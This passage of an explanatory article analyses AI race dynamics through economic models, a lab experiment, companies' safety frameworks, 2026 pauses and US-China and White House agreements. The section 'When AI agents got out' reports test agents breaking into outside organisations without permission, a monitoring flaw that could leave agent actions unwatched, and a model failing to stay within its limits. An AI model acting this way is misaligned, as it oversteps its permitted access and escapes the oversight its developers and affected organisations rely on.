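Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future gains, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one-half, the total requirement is about 8.3%. If a common rule delays every lab, the requirement is only r, or 0.25%, because each lab's odds stay the same.

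Racing labs facing a 75% risk would turn down an extra month unless delaying all of them by a month cut the risk to about 73%. Under a shared rule, they would accept a month's delay that cut it by as little as 0.06 percentage points. Even this rule is based only on the labs' own losses. The public has much more to lose and might want to go slower still.

Gan also varies the prize while keeping the value of a head start fixed. If the prize makes up a quarter of the industry's final value instead of half, the risk falls from 75% to 49%. If it makes up three-quarters, the risk rises to 81%. At that point the labs are using all the computing power they can for capability research, so an even larger prize could not make them go faster in this model.

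### How much weight Gan's numbers can bear

Gan's figures come from a single-author preprint and are illustrations, not estimates of what real labs would do. He took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to match that share. The model therefore assumes, rather than shows, that a prize would make labs race this fast, and it calculates what would happen without the prize.

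The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan lowers the risk from racing to 25%, a common rule reduces that risk to 3.8%. The contest then accounts for 69% of the reduction if he removes it first and 20% if he removes it second. The average is 44%, so risk that falls on others becomes the larger cause.

If the racing risk is below about 11.8%, the labs would spend at least half of their computing power on capability research even if speed did not affect who won the prize, because they are impatient and ignore some of the danger. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% to 10%, which is below this threshold. The comparison is loose because those surveys did not ask about labs developing AI at full speed, but someone who accepts the lower estimates can't use Gan's main result to blame the prize.

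The assumed speed of progress also matters. If the racing period lasts less than about 13 months, no prize contest in the model makes labs settle on a 50% research share. Under the original contest, labs race even harder, because a short enough period leaves less time for anything to go wrong. With a contest half as decisive as in the main example, the risk falls to 49%.

Labs also respond to better safety research by speeding up, which offsets some of its benefit. In one of Gan's cases, safety research becomes 25% more productive. This would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace, but because they speed up, the risk falls only to 66%.

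### Racing when the prize is no longer worth it

More labs make the race riskier in Gan's main comparison. Two labs spend 11% of their computing power on capability research and face a 53% risk. With three labs, the figures are 50% and 75%, and with four, they are 95% and 81%. Gan assumes that adding labs creates no extra danger at a given speed, so the increase comes entirely from how the labs behave. If each new lab does add its own danger, individual labs may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases he tested, which had up to five labs.

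Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the whole industry towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, the firms race even though each expects that achieving AGI would do the firm itself more harm than good.

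A firm that stays out of the race would still suffer if someone else caused a catastrophe. Dziuda said in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Companies in the simple contest described earlier kept spending for the same reason. A lab leader can therefore build AI while warning that it may cause a disaster, without contradicting himself.

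### When danger makes rivals slow down

If the danger is great enough, competitors may restrain themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety knowledge improves at its own steady rate, and danger begins when the best AI gets ahead of that knowledge. Both firms can make money until a disaster ends their profits, so the race is not winner-take-all.

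Say that a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's profit by 6% and lowers its rival's by 4%, and that safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. In a simple version of the model, where the annual risk stays constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, the firms behave as follows:

| Annual risk of disaster | What the firms can settle into |
| --- | --- |
| Below 1% | Racing |
| 1% to 3% | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
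| Above 3% | Keeping pace with safety |

The lower threshold is (1 − g) × (α − β) and the upper one is (1 − g) × α. Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, α is the gain from a firm's own progress, and β is the loss from its rival's progress. Between the thresholds, both firms prefer to keep pace with safety. But a firm that slows down while its rival races gives up its lead and gets only a short break from the danger.

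A larger reward for progress raises both thresholds. If a year of progress were worth 12% instead of 6%, the thresholds would rise to 4% and 6%. At an annual risk of 3.5%, both firms would then race, whereas with the smaller reward they would have slowed down.

A reward that comes more at the rival's expense has a different effect. If each firm's progress took 5% from the other instead of 4%, the lower threshold would fall from 1% to 0.5%, and the upper one would not change. If both firms raced, they would mostly cancel out each other's gains, so they would have more to gain by agreeing to go slowly. Fierce rivalry therefore does not always make restraint harder, although the firms could still end up racing.

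Information also has a different effect when competitors can respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm can stop for good, and the outcome depends on how soon its rival notices. If each firm sees at once that the other has stopped, the race ends before the danger passes a certain limit. A firm at that limit can stop and trust its rival to stop too, because the extra profit from another step would not be worth the rival's added risk of losing all its profits. If each firm is slow to find out that the other has stopped, both may keep going until disaster is certain. The same happens if each has too little trust that its rival is rational.

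Faster detection of a rival's actions does not always help. When firms trust each other moderately, it can lead each to wait for the other to stop first. Stopping immediately becomes attractive again only when detection is very fast. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also finds that restraint is generally harder to sustain if firms can keep new models secret for longer, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

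These findings fit with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, because competitors learn different things in each case. A leader can become less careful when it learns that a rival is close behind, but learning that a rival has slowed down can make it safe to slow down too. Public test scores mostly show how close the labs are and reveal much less about how fast each lab is working on unreleased models.

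### What if safety also makes a better product?

Most of these models assume that safety slows a developer down. Rendall and colleagues treat this as a fact, writing that building AGI without regard for safety is "faster and easier". But customers may prefer a safer AI. A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how much this matters. Suppose better sales win back a fraction q of the ground that a team loses by taking precautions. The leader can then afford safety of

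Δ ÷ (e × (1 − q)).

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 70% if safety work recovers none of the speed it takes away. The risk falls to 40% if safety work recovers half of that speed, and to zero if it recovers 70%. If safety work adds more speed than it takes away, the most careful team is also the fastest, and a larger prize gives every team more reason to be careful.

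The effect of a larger prize probably depends on the kind of safety. A company whose AI deletes customers' files will lose business, so it has a strong incentive to fix the problem. But an AI that would resist human control once it became powerful enough might be just as useful as a safe one until then, and customers couldn't tell the two apart. Competition could therefore make AI much more reliable at everyday work while doing little to reduce that danger.

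The other common assumption is that one winner takes the prize. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only one team can finish first, but labs in Gan's model keep some value even if they lose, and both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model earn profits. These labs and firms still race when the risk is low enough or the reward for speed is high enough. So competitors may cut safety even if winning the AI race does not mean winning everything else, though a smaller prize usually gives them less reason to.

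The models also mostly assume that every competitor knows how dangerous the technology is, whereas real labs have to guess. If several labs would each stop when they think the risk outweighs the reward, the one that most underestimates the risk will keep going the longest, and the others may then feel they have to follow it.

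## Have competitors cut safety to stay ahead?

Companies seldom admit to cutting corners because a rival was catching up. Researchers can watch every choice in a laboratory game, but for real companies the evidence is what they publish, what their staff tell reporters and what they do after something goes wrong.

### A race between paid volunteers

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each person ran an imaginary company in a race against one other player. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

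Each round also paid the players a few points:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe player earns | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe player earns | 2.4 | 2 |

At the end, the player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2. Tied players split the prize. Only a winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

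Even with the 90% maximum, players had a strong incentive to choose unsafe. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses safe. If the other player also always chooses safe, they tie and earn 59 points each. If the other player chooses unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, and earns about 99 points on average.

Players often gave in to this temptation. After the first round, they chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. They were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting data that they would be. A separate test of how much people liked to gamble also didn't predict who would be unsafe.

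The researchers added the 10% group after the first results surprised them. Its players were somewhat less careful, but 69% of them came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. When the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous choice. A player's odds of choosing the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the round before. For a player who would otherwise choose it half the time, that means choosing it about 70% of the time.

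The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people unsafe, is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen unsafe, a bigger lead was instead associated with more unsafe play in the estimates, possibly because people who keep choosing unsafe tend to get ahead.

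Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so someone would need to repeat the experiment to confirm the patterns. The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less careful, because it had no comparison group of players without rivals. The players risked only their own small bonuses, whereas an AI company can harm people who never joined the race. Companies also have customers, regulators and reputations to consider.

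The finding about copying is still relevant to AI companies because two of them have written policies that let them relax their precautions if a rival takes fewer.

### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models for danger. Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester called the change "reckless" and said this was a time to be more cautious. The Financial Times, which spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, also found that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

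Both accounts connect the change to OpenAI's race with its competitors, and City AM names Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI explained the changes to its testing differently in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after the newspaper report. The company said it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests that could keep up. It said its experts still carried out "deep dives".

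These explanations are compatible. A computer can run tests in an hour that once took people a week, and a small update needs less checking than a new model. But automated tests mostly look for dangers that people have already thought of, and people need time to discover new ones. OpenAI also chose how often to release models, and strong competitors are an obvious reason to release them often. There is good evidence that testing times fell, but the evidence that competition was the reason is weaker, because it comes from reporters and unnamed sources and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

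Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but did not publish its model card, the document that describes a model's testing and limits, until the middle of April. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company considered this version experimental and had already tested it for safety. If so, Google delayed only the documentation. Still, for about three weeks, people could use the model while outside experts could not check the test results. Google did not say that competition caused the delay.

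### What a careless rival would allow OpenAI to do

OpenAI's 2025 framework mentions competitors directly. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. It set itself four conditions:

- It would first confirm that the risks had really changed.
- It would acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
- It would check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
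- It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

A reasonable argument for this is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI may prevent little harm by making its own model refuse. The public announcement would also make it harder for OpenAI to lower its standards quietly.

But several companies could reason the same way. Suppose a careless company releases a model with safeguards that score 20 on some scale, and a careful one lowers its own from 80 to 50. The careful company is still more protective than the careless one and may have added little to the total risk. A third company with a similar policy can then point to two competitors below 80 and lower its own safeguards. Each company judges the risk it adds against a level that the previous one has already raised, so all of them can meet their conditions while the total risk rises.

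At the same time, OpenAI stopped treating mass persuasion as a risk covered by the framework, a decision that Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, put in their headline. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including limits on using its products for political campaigning. It also said it now prioritized risks that met five tests, such as being measurable and being either instantaneous or irreversible. Critics can reasonably disagree with that choice, but it has no clear connection to competition, so it isn't evidence of racing.

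### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each required, and committed Anthropic to pause if a model was about to reach a level for which the company lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

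The promise always had an exception. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case Anthropic promised to press the American government for regulation. OpenAI introduced a similar clause about rivals six months later.

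In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company said the change was "driven by a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

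Competition was therefore a stated cause, although Anthropic was preparing for a situation that it said had "not yet arisen". Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons, including that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

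Anthropic also thought one company might be unable to provide some future safeguards on its own. It cited RAND's finding that the strongest level of protection against model theft, meant to stop the most capable governments, was "currently not possible". It complained that governments had moved slowly and come to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety.

The new policy links delay to the positions of Anthropic's competitors. It covers "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace or greatly speed up large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons or AI itself. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations:

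- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is under control, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither situation looks likely at the moment. The lead changes so often that a company would rarely have clear evidence that nobody was close behind. The other promise does not apply if even one competitor is careless. Anthropic has not committed to delaying in a close race with one reckless company, although it can still choose to.

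Williams and Freund were at first mostly critical of Anthropic's policy change but became more positive after studying it. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use its decision as an excuse. A pause would also have been a convincing signal that the danger was serious. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also report that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have serious consequences. They would rather Anthropic say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would not keep.

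They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguards it already had. It weakened its promises about future ones, including protection against theft by governments, which became a recommendation for the whole industry. In exchange, it promised to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. Anthropic still writes these reports itself, and the policy requires outside review only in limited circumstances.

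Anthropic's main argument depends on its being more careful than the companies that would overtake it. Anthropic may be more careful, but the leaders of any lab can believe the same about themselves. If five labs all think the world is safer with them in front, all five have a reason to keep going. The argument is also hard to test, since nobody can see what would have happened if Anthropic had stopped.

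Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. The latest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

### When AI agents got out

In 2026, AI agents being tested at several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, reached outside systems without permission. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These incidents show that the companies' precautions failed, but not whether the companies had rushed.

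The companies mostly blamed mistakes in setting up their systems. OpenAI attributed an incident in September to a configuration error, and Anthropic said it had misconfigured the evaluations in which its models broke into three organisations, according to Anadolu Agency.

Outside reviewers also found problems with oversight. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. In October they reported several new weaknesses, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting safeguards it had in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

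Neither explanation includes haste. Rushing makes mistakes more likely, but careful people also misconfigure complicated software, especially when the AI inside it is better than they expected at finding a way out. Stronger evidence of haste would be a record of managers refusing staff requests for more time because a competitor was about to release something. No such evidence has come out about these incidents.

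Competition could also have contributed indirectly. Companies have to test their newest models to learn how dangerous they are, and the tests become riskier as the models improve. If competition makes models improve faster than companies learn to contain them, accidents will become more common even if no company skips a safety step. Fudenberg and Koh describe this gap between progress and safety knowledge in their model.

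### Companies that slowed down

Several of the labs stopped work or held back products after these incidents, which we would not expect if they were willing to sacrifice anything to stay ahead.

OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that for two weeks in August it had paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and that it had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. At the end of that month, Anthropic said in a post that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg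 said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, but suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

The most recent delay is at Anthropic. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pre-training for its next flagship model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage of building a model.

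| What the company did | What came first | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI paused some training in August | Agents broke into another company's systems in July | Two weeks |
| Anthropic halted some tests and training in the summer | Its models had broken into three organisations | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI paused training in September | An agent gained limited internet access | Until 1 October, 11 days after the incident |
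| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Worrying results in internal tests | No new release date reported |
| Meta delayed a Muse model | Safety and security concerns before release | Not reported |
| Anthropic postponed pre-training in November | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

The first three steps came after something had gone wrong, or nearly had, outside the company. They show that a lab will pause when a failure becomes public, but it could have paused for selfish reasons, just as a car maker recalls a car with faulty brakes. Customers, investors and the police would have been unhappy if it had carried on, and an AI that breaks into other companies is a bad product.

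The last three are better evidence of restraint, because the companies acted before releasing the model or, in Anthropic's case, before training it. OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell within weeks. Still, nobody outside OpenAI knows how bad the test results were, and a model that ignores its limits might have lost the company more customers than it gained.

OpenAI did real safety work during its September pause. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and they found flaws that OpenAI had not known about, including one in widely used software whose developers have since released a fix. But OpenAI resumed training three weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings.

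Anthropic also says it has used the extra time to move dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, monitoring and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company says it has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes them harder to steal. It expects to recover part of the lost time because smaller research projects are continuing.

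Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, so the news could not reduce the amount it had raised, but it could have reduced the value of the shares its staff and founders still owned. Some of the pressure to delay may have come from employees. Many at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and some want to stop training new ones, according to an Axios report republished in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Amodei confirmed parts of the report and said Anthropic had also pushed back its model release schedule.

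### Did rivals gain from the pauses?

The short pauses caused only small technical setbacks. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a company that stopped completely for 11 days would fall about 0.4 points behind, and one that stopped for six weeks about 1.6 points. The uncertainty in a single model's score is several times larger than either. OpenAI's August pause also did not stop it from competing. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest training run.

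Six weeks can still matter commercially. The typical model stays at the top of the index for only slightly longer than that, and Anthropic has earned most of its revenue from models less than six months old. Shelving a finished model could cost more, because the company has already paid to train it. The loss of GPT-6.1 Astra may be one reason OpenAI's annualised revenue barely moved in the autumn, but cheaper models and OpenAI's own price cuts could also explain it, and the published figures aren't detailed enough to separate these causes.

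The companies also slowed down at similar times, so each lost less than it would have by stopping alone while its rivals sped up. OpenAI and Anthropic both had work on hold in August, and in September the heads of the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within hours of each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

A company that accepts a short pause might therefore refuse a long one. Anthropic may soon face that choice. Amodei says the company will extend its delay if he is not satisfied with its progress on security by January, when a competitor may be about to release a better model.

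## What would make racing less attractive?

Competitors would race less hard if winning brought fewer benefits, if their rivals had to slow down too, or if they came to think that racing would hurt them. One problem with most proposals for bringing this about is that a competitor has to trust promises that its rivals could gain from breaking.

### Sharing the winner's profits

Under a windfall clause, AI companies promise to give a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020 as a way to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race and finds that it could also make the race safer.

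A windfall clause lowers enmity, which pushes the leader in that model to skimp on safety, because the donated part of the prize is worth as much to the loser as to the winner. If the winner gives away a share τ of its prize, and the companies value a donated dollar at d times a dollar they keep, the clause multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τ + τ × d).

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3, enmity is 0.5, and the companies value donations at 80% of what they keep. In the table, a safe win with no donation is worth 100 to the leader.

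| Share of the prize given away | Risk of disaster | Leader's average result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 40% | 60 |
| 25% | 24% | 72 |
| 50% | 0% | 90 |
| 100% | 0% | 80 |

The leader does better with the clause even if it gives everything away, because without the clause it has a 40% chance of disaster. Bova and colleagues also find that firms are more willing to join the clause when the race is more dangerous. A firm that joins early and later learns it is ahead usually still prefers the clause to no clause, though it would like to give away less.

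All of this depends on the companies caring about the causes. If they saw no value in donations, the clause would not affect safety, because it would make winning less valuable without making losing less bad. In the example, the leader can gain from joining only if it values a donated dollar at more than about 38 cents. Donations would also do little to reassure someone who fears what a rival would do with its power.

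Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no company has to be generous alone. But then a single holdout, such as a new start-up or a Chinese lab, could block it. Bova and colleagues also acknowledge that the winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts. OpenAI's history is not encouraging. In 2019 it capped its investors' returns and promised any excess to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap when it reorganised in 2025, before it had made any profit.

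### Keeping the winner from shutting others out

A government could also make it harder for the winner to take over other industries. For example, it could require a leading lab to sell its model to every bank on the same terms, and forbid the lab from favouring any bank it owns. The winner might still earn a huge income, but would be less likely to gain control of banking.

Customers that belong to rival labs are a harder case. A law that forced OpenAI to keep serving Cursor, for example, could also have helped xAI catch up. An exemption for such customers would avoid this, but labs might use it as an excuse to cut off other competitors.

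Competition policy can also conflict with safety. Regulators normally want more companies in a market, but in models by Gan and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more frontier labs make the race more dangerous. Rules that protect companies that use AI avoid this conflict, because they reduce the prize for winning without adding labs to the race.

### Publishing research

Gan finds that if every lab immediately published all its capability advances, the labs would slow down as much as they would under a common rule. No lab could get ahead, and a lab's own research would speed it up less because all the labs would move forward together. The benefit to the lab would no longer be large compared with the danger it bears.

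In practice, publication would fall short of this. A lab that published three months late would keep a three-month head start, and labs could keep some research secret. Publication would also help foreign rivals, an effect Gan's model leaves out. A government would probably have to force labs to publish, since they would be giving up the advantage they are racing for.

Openness also makes misuse easier. Rendall and colleagues cite warnings that AI could help states or other groups invent biological weapons. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't take them back, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Free models make leading less profitable by limiting what the leader can charge, but they are also available to terrorists. Sharing safety methods would be less risky than publishing models, but labs would still compete on capability.

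### Slowing every lab at once

Calls to slow the whole industry became more prominent in 2026, with the July letter "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk posted "Dario is right". The two labs' promises concerned oversight and did not limit speed.

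Anthropic later postponed training its next flagship model, but Gan's model suggests that one lab can achieve only a limited amount alone. His three racing labs usually spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, and at that level the risk is 75%. The table shows what happens if one of them spends less.

| The slower lab's spending on capability research | Its rivals' spending | Risk if only one lab slows down | Risk if the same limit binds all three |
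| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even a lab that almost stops achieves only 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would. Its rivals slow down a little in this example, but they could speed up instead if the prize were smaller compared with what every lab keeps whether or not it wins. Even a moderate common rule, which delayed AI by no more than 12 months, would cut the risk from 75% to 47%.

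A voluntary version of the rule would be unstable, because each lab could gain by speeding up while the others kept to it. In Gan's model, a lab that secretly got three months ahead of two equally advanced rivals would raise its chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 39%, and a year's lead would raise it to 55%. Inspectors therefore need to catch cheating within months.

Inspectors would have to check different things for different rules. Satellites can find large data centres, so a limit on the number of chips would be easier to enforce than a limit on how labs use them. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Inspectors would need access to a lab's computers or records to see whether it was training a new model or serving customers. Evaluators who already worked inside the labs might be able to get this access. Rendall and colleagues also think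 AGI itself could help monitor agreements.

An agreement between competitors to delay their products could also break competition law. Gan points to American guidance under which the authorities weigh the benefits and harms of some joint research and standard-setting. He thinks the law should treat agreements on safety or the pace of research differently from agreements on prices, but he does not claim to have shown that an exemption would be harmless.

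### When a country would choose to pause

A government might also slow down in its own interest. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country's choice between racing and pausing depends on five variables:

- The lead, which affects each country's chance of winning.
- Uncertainty, σ. When it is high, a small advantage in capability or speed matters less.
- The winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0, if the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, if the loser gets nothing.
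- Safety, s, which is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.
- The cost of a catastrophe, C, measured against the value of a safe win. If C is 3, a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

If its rival pauses, a country should pause too when

C > W ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × (rival's chance) − 1.

If its rival races, it should still pause when

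C > s × W ÷ (1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × (rival's chance) − 1.

Here s is the safety of a racing country, B is (1 − s) ÷ σ, and the rival's chance is its probability of winning if both countries make the same choice. The formulas give these results:

| Situation | Both race | Both pause only if they trust each other | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | C above 8.9 |
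| One country ahead by 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.4 | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 | C above 3.6 |
| Level, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | Never | C above 5.9 |
| Level, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | Never | C above 2.2 |

A leader that is 0.2 ahead has an 88% chance of winning if both countries make the same choice, so it gains little by racing. The follower has only a 12% chance unless it races while the leader pauses, so a catastrophe would have to be worse to deter the follower than to deter the leader. When the countries are tied, each is better off racing if the other races, unless a catastrophe would be extremely bad.

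Sharing the benefits of AI between countries would help by lowering W. If the loser could expect 30% of what the winner gets, two evenly matched countries that trusted each other would pause once C passed 0.8 instead of 1.6. But the winner would have to keep its promise to share after becoming much more powerful than everyone else. Putin made such a promise in 2017, and it is hard to imagine the United States relying on it. Trump does not want to share America's lead with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

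The model may make pausing look better than it is. Even when both countries pause, one of them still wins, and its AI is completely safe. A real pause might not solve the safety problem, and under a permanent ban nobody would get the prize. Somebody always wins in the model's equations, so σ measures how much luck affects who wins. It doesn't measure doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, which is partly how Roussel and colleagues interpret it.

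One paper argues that leaders increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, which would make a pause more likely. It cites a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed in 2023, and President Biden's AI safety order. But one poll does not show a trend, and Trump has since revoked Biden's order. Two of the paper's seven contributors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which commissioned the poll and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

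### What the United States and China have agreed

Two countries that would both pause if they trusted each other need a way to build that trust. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange scheduled for November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, though the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

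The US and China have agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent escaped from an American lab and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, China might think the American government had attacked it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the countries would probably use the channel if an agent gained unauthorised access. But he said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which ones to share. The announcement did not settle which incidents would count, what information the countries would share or when the channel would open, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

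On 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China had begun an AI dialogue and were establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. His wording suggests the channel was not yet working. He also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the summit's results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He says China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still thinks the talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence in each other.

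### The White House Accord

Four days after the summit, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four commitments:

- Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems.
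- An internal team that checks the controls and makes sure someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees the whole process.

The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Accord does not name a common auditor or require a particular testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company could choose a lenient auditor. The text allows that governments might eventually turn its commitments into law.

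Gan argues that the Accord will not slow the race, even if it becomes law, because each lab would still gain as much from being fast. He models what would happen if audits led every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%. Racing labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. With the same share for safety, a common rule on speed would reduce the risk to 4%.

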